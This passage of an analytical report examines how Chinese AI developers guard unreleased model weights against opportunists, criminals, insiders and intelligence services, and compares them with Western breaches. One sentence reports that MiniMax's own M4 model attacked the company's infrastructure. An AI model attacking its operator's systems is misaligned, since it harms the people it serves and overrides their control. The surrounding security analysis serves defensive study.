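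- Serious incident reporting covers a company's promises and record on telling governments and other developers when something goes wrong.

A low grade therefore reflects missing disclosure much more than poor security. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so the experts had to judge them mostly on public material. DeepSeek got an F for its safety framework because it had not published one. Its December policy might earn it a better grade in the next edition, even if its security has not changed.

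The index grades companies on tests of how their models behave as well as on disclosure. In the area that includes those tests, Zhipu and Alibaba got a C- and DeepSeek a D-. But a model that answers dangerous questions can be stored on a very secure server. One indicator in the same area covers whether a developer stops people from removing a model's safeguards by further training, which is extremely difficult once anyone can download the weights. A company can therefore lose marks for publishing one model, however well it guards the others.

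In its survey answers, Zhipu said that it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, had held a live emergency drill in the past year, and had a named incident commander with a round-the-clock duty roster. These answers are more specific than anything in DeepSeek's privacy policy, but the institute had to take them on trust. The measures also would not affect a stolen copy of a model.

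DeepSeek's silence about its security is weak evidence that it lacks strong defences, since a company that has them has a commercial reason to advertise them, particularly to business customers. However, DeepSeek may see no benefit in describing its security. It has no listed shares, so it doesn't have to publish the kind of report that Zhipu did, and it attracts many of its users with low prices and free downloads.

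### Can a company prove its security without exposing it?

Developers have a good reason to keep the details of their defences secret. A list of the machines that hold checkpoints, the staff who can open them and the faults that engineers have yet to fix would save an attacker weeks of work. Large company networks nearly always contain mistakes, and a detailed description of the network makes them easier to find. Secrecy therefore helps, although security engineers often argue that a good system should remain safe even if an attacker knows its design, as long as the keys stay secret.

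This argument doesn't justify keeping everything secret. Google DeepMind, for example, has published the level of security it recommends for models with particular dangerous abilities, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. An attacker who reads this learns how strong the company wants its defences to be, but not how they work.

An independent audit could provide better evidence without revealing much more. The auditor could sign a confidentiality agreement, inspect the training cluster and try to steal a dummy checkpoint. Only the company would get the full results, but the public would get a page stating which systems the auditor examined, what kind of attacker it imitated, and whether the company had fixed the serious faults.

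AI companies already accept similar arrangements when outsiders test their models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers work under confidentiality agreements before a release and that some government findings stay private. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, published its findings after OpenAI removed some details, and said the removals did not change its conclusions. DeepSeek gave Concordia AI at least as much freedom in testing V4 Pro 0813.

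Auditing the security of weights would be harder to arrange. The auditor's notes would become a target for thieves, and a Chinese developer could hardly invite an American firm into its training cluster while the government restricts its engineers' travel. A Chinese auditor could do the work, but foreign readers might doubt its independence. Even so, a signed statement of what the auditor tested would be better evidence than a company's own promise. Companies that hold important data must already send Chinese regulators an annual risk assessment, so publishing a short summary would take them little extra work.

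## Would these protections stop someone stealing an unreleased model?

The known protections would probably stop a thief who only looks for unsecured systems on the internet. They also make it harder for a foreign company to hire the people who built a model. No public evidence shows that they would stop a determined insider or a foreign intelligence service. How well the protections work depends largely on where a developer keeps its weights, and some Chinese companies train models on rented machines in other countries.

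### Training in other people's data centres

In early March 2025, four engineers from a Chinese AI company flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training a model. Huang and Lin (2025) write in the Wall Street Journal report *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* that the company had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. American export controls make such chips hard to get in China, and sending the data over the internet could have taken months. Huang and Lin do not name the company.

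The engineers planned to bring the model home, and later returned with several hundred gigabytes of data, including model parameters. They had carried 60 drives on the outward trip, but the results would have fitted on one of them. Encryption would have made a lost or seized drive useless to anyone without the key, but Huang and Lin don't say whether the engineers encrypted the results.

Malaysia's government said it was checking the story, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The story is fairly credible because it draws on people involved in the planning and a company registration document.

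Other developers train abroad too. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia in late 2025, according to two people quoted in The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), reprinted from the Financial Times. Chinese companies typically lease data centres there from non-Chinese firms that own and run them. Data-centre staff told the Chinese business magazine Caijing, in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026), that many companies now train abroad and serve their users from machines in China. In July 2026, White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", as Quartz (2026) reported.

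DeepSeek is an exception because it trains in China, according to the Financial Times' sources, who said it had built up a large cluster of Nvidia chips there before the American bans. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on newer Nvidia chips, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Arab News. Its unfinished models are therefore probably in China, though they may be far from Hangzhou.

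### Who else can reach a rented machine

When a developer rents servers, the owner's technicians can remove a drive, and the owner's administrators may be able to read the stored data. Encryption protects a checkpoint on a disk, but the weights have to be decrypted for ordinary chips to train them. Some newer Nvidia chips can shield data even from the machine's administrator, if the tenant sets this up properly. No public account describes whether Chinese tenants do. When the lease ends, the tenant also has to make sure nobody keeps a copy.

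Hiding the tenant's identity involves more people. The company in Huang and Lin's report first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. After Nvidia and its vendors began auditing chip users more strictly, the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity instead. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. Such an arrangement also makes a theft awkward to report. According to Caijing, renting computing abroad was mostly legal, but concealing a tenant's real controller from the provider could break American law.

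The host country's police and intelligence services can search a building, question staff or inspect luggage at the airport, which they could not do in China.

Chinese law may do little to protect an unreleased model trained abroad. Companies can't move private data out of the country, so they have to train in China when they customise a model with a Chinese client's data. But the draft export catalogue covers technology leaving China, and a model trained in Malaysia is created outside China. The draft might apply to the training code that engineers bring with them, but the finished weights are never exported from China.

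A new American rule may push some of this training back to China. BIS (2026), the US export-control agency, announced the rule in November to stop companies getting round its chip controls by renting computing in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The 300 servers in Malaysia would have exceeded it if they held eight H100s each, a common arrangement. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on that scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

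The effect could be large because Chinese companies dominate Southeast Asia's market for rented computing, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). If they move training back to China, fewer foreign technicians will work near their model weights, but the risk of theft will grow if they instead hide behind more intermediaries.

### From opportunists to intelligence services

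Passwords and firewalls are enough to stop opportunistic attackers, who look for unsecured systems, but DeepSeek left a log database open. No unreleased weights from the five developers are known to have surfaced, so the weights have probably been better protected than those logs.

A developer can also be exposed through a service it uses. Holmes reports in *Hugging Face Confronts a New Security Flaw; Creators Share Their AI Skepticism* that researchers at Wiz uploaded a malicious model to Hugging Face and found that they could read and alter other customers' private models. A Chinese developer that uploads its weights there privately before a release depends on Hugging Face's security as well as its own.

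Criminal groups work harder, buying stolen passwords, tricking employees and breaking into suppliers. Zhipu says it has the usual defences, such as login checks and a divided network, but no outsider has published a test of them. MiniMax admitted that its own M4 model attacked the company's infrastructure, which suggests that a skilled group might have got in too. Such a group might still ignore the weights, since user records are smaller and easier to sell. An unreleased flagship model would be more useful for demanding a ransom.

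A company that hires a rival's engineers mostly gets what they remember. Travel limits make such hiring harder for foreign companies, and trade-secret law applies if an engineer takes documents, but neither prevents engineers from changing jobs within China. Luo Fuli, who worked on DeepSeek's V2 model, moved to the phone maker Xiaomi and was leading its model team by late 2025. There is no suggestion that she took files, and a competitor may not need them if it can hire someone with her experience.

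An insider is much more dangerous because they may already have permission to open the weights. The remaining protections are internal controls, such as records of each copy, and the threat of prison. ByteDance alleged that an intern tampered with its training code for two months, which suggests how long an insider might go unnoticed. None of the five developers has published how many employees can read an unfinished checkpoint, although this would be one of the most useful numbers to have.

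A foreign intelligence service can recruit an insider, break in remotely and approach the owner of a rented data centre at the same time. The United States clearly knows something about these companies. The official who said DeepSeek's chips were in Inner Mongolia also said DeepSeek would remove technical signs that it had used them, and declined to say how the government knew. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) describes software that switches routes automatically when an American company blocks it, and tests that detect whether the answers have been deliberately degraded. Kratsios described a similar "internal platform" at Moonshot.

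Many of these details could have come from American developers' logs, especially if Chinese engineers used American models to write the software. Satellite images or chip suppliers could have revealed the data centre. None of this shows that an American agency has copied any weights. An agency might want the weights to assess a model before release, but it has less reason to steal a model weaker than American ones.

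DeepSeek has kept at least one unreleased model, V4, away from American companies. *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, says Reuters could not determine why. Huawei got a pre-release version several weeks early so that it could adapt its software. It also had a team of engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters in late 2025. Sharing the model with Huawei keeps it within Chinese companies but gives spies a second place to steal it from. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which newspapers published in 2014, described how the NSA had broken into Huawei's network.

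The developer's own government may not need to steal a model, because its security services can lawfully demand data. If they have obtained any weights, somebody else could also steal the weights from them.

The research organisation RAND has proposed five security levels for protecting model weights. The lowest is meant to stop amateurs and the highest to stop the most capable states. Too little is public about the five developers' security to place any of them on that scale.

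| Thief | Main protection | Evidence that it works | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist | Passwords and firewalls | Moderate: no weights have surfaced, but DeepSeek left its logs open | What else has been open |
| Criminal group | Login checks, divided networks, monitoring | Weak: Zhipu's own account, and MiniMax's admission of flaws | Whether any group has got in |
| Rival recruiting staff | Travel limits, trade-secret law | Plausible against foreign companies, weak within China | How much departing staff have passed on |
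| Insider | Limited access, records of copying, prison sentences | Very little | How many people can read a checkpoint |
| Foreign intelligence service | All of the above, and training in China | None | Whether any service has copied weights |
| Chinese government | Legal limits on what officials may collect | None | Whether officials have asked for weights |

### Are Western developers any better?

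Western developers have had serious failures too. In 2025 Wiz searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for secrets leaked by companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of mostly American private AI companies. The search included employees' personal accounts and deleted copies of projects. Wiz's *Exposure Report* found working keys or other credentials from 65% of the companies that used GitHub.

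One company, which Wiz did not have permission to name, had leaked a token that gave access to about 1,000 private models. Its employees' keys also exposed the training data for many private models. Some of the models may have been small experiments, but this leak is closer to a theft of unreleased weights than anything researchers have published about the five Chinese developers. Almost half of Wiz's warnings to companies did not reach them or got no response.

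The study has no figures for Chinese developers, so it can't show whether they leak more than other developers. It reports that ordinary scanning tools often miss keys issued by Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, so leaks of those keys may go unnoticed for longer.

Weights have also leaked from Western companies. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an unpublished Mistral model. Both developers had given the files to other people, so neither leak required a break-in. DeepSeek takes a similar risk when it shares a model with Huawei.

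The record for the largest American companies includes intrusions as well as mistakes:

- A hacker got into an OpenAI staff forum in early 2023. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but not the public, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). The hacker is not thought to have reached training data or algorithms.
- Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 that Russian state hackers had read senior executives' emails. They got in by guessing the password of an old test account, and later reached some of its source code.
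- Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code through a packaging error, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026).
- Outsiders reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in 2026 by guessing its online address. Tom's Hardware reports that they worked out the address partly from data that hackers had stolen from a supplier, Mercor. This kind of access lets someone use a model but doesn't give them its weights.

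This record does not support the claim that Chinese developers protect their models worse than Western ones. It probably makes Western companies look worse by comparison than they are, because more researchers, journalists and courts examine them, and listed American companies must tell investors about serious breaches, while Chinese companies' reports to their regulators can stay private.

The evidence does support the narrower claim that Chinese developers disclose less. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights, and said this level of security was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders. None of the five Chinese developers has published a comparable statement about which thieves it expects to stop. However, Anthropic's statement is only its own account of its security, and OpenAI's silence in 2023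 shows that Western companies don't always disclose either.

### Does state control make theft harder?

The best argument that state involvement improves security is that a developer may otherwise spend too little on preventing theft, because it bears only part of the harm if a thief releases a dangerous model. The state can make it spend more. Officials also know about foreign spying operations that a start-up would not detect, and they can investigate suspects or stop them at the border. Government action taken for other reasons can help too. For example, the inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly led other companies to audit themselves. The government may also be giving developers detailed security instructions in private, so the lack of a published standard is only weak evidence that it gives them none.

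The opposing argument is that most of the known measures, such as travel approvals and the order to undo the sale of Manus, block transfers that would otherwise be legal, so they wouldn't stop a thief, who wouldn't seek permission. Regulators have announced no penalty for DeepSeek's open database, yet they acted within two weeks when Anthropic reported that customers' data had reached its servers.

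The best support for this second argument is that by September 2026 some executives' spouses needed permission for even a short trip, while Chinese companies were still training models abroad in data centres that foreigners owned and ran. A government concerned mainly with theft would probably have dealt with the data centres first. But Beijing has a good reason to tolerate the risk, because its developers need the chips.

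The second argument fits the public evidence better, although the measures may still deter some insiders. A Chinese security standard for storing weights would strengthen the first argument, as would a penalty for a developer that left a model exposed when nothing had gone abroad.
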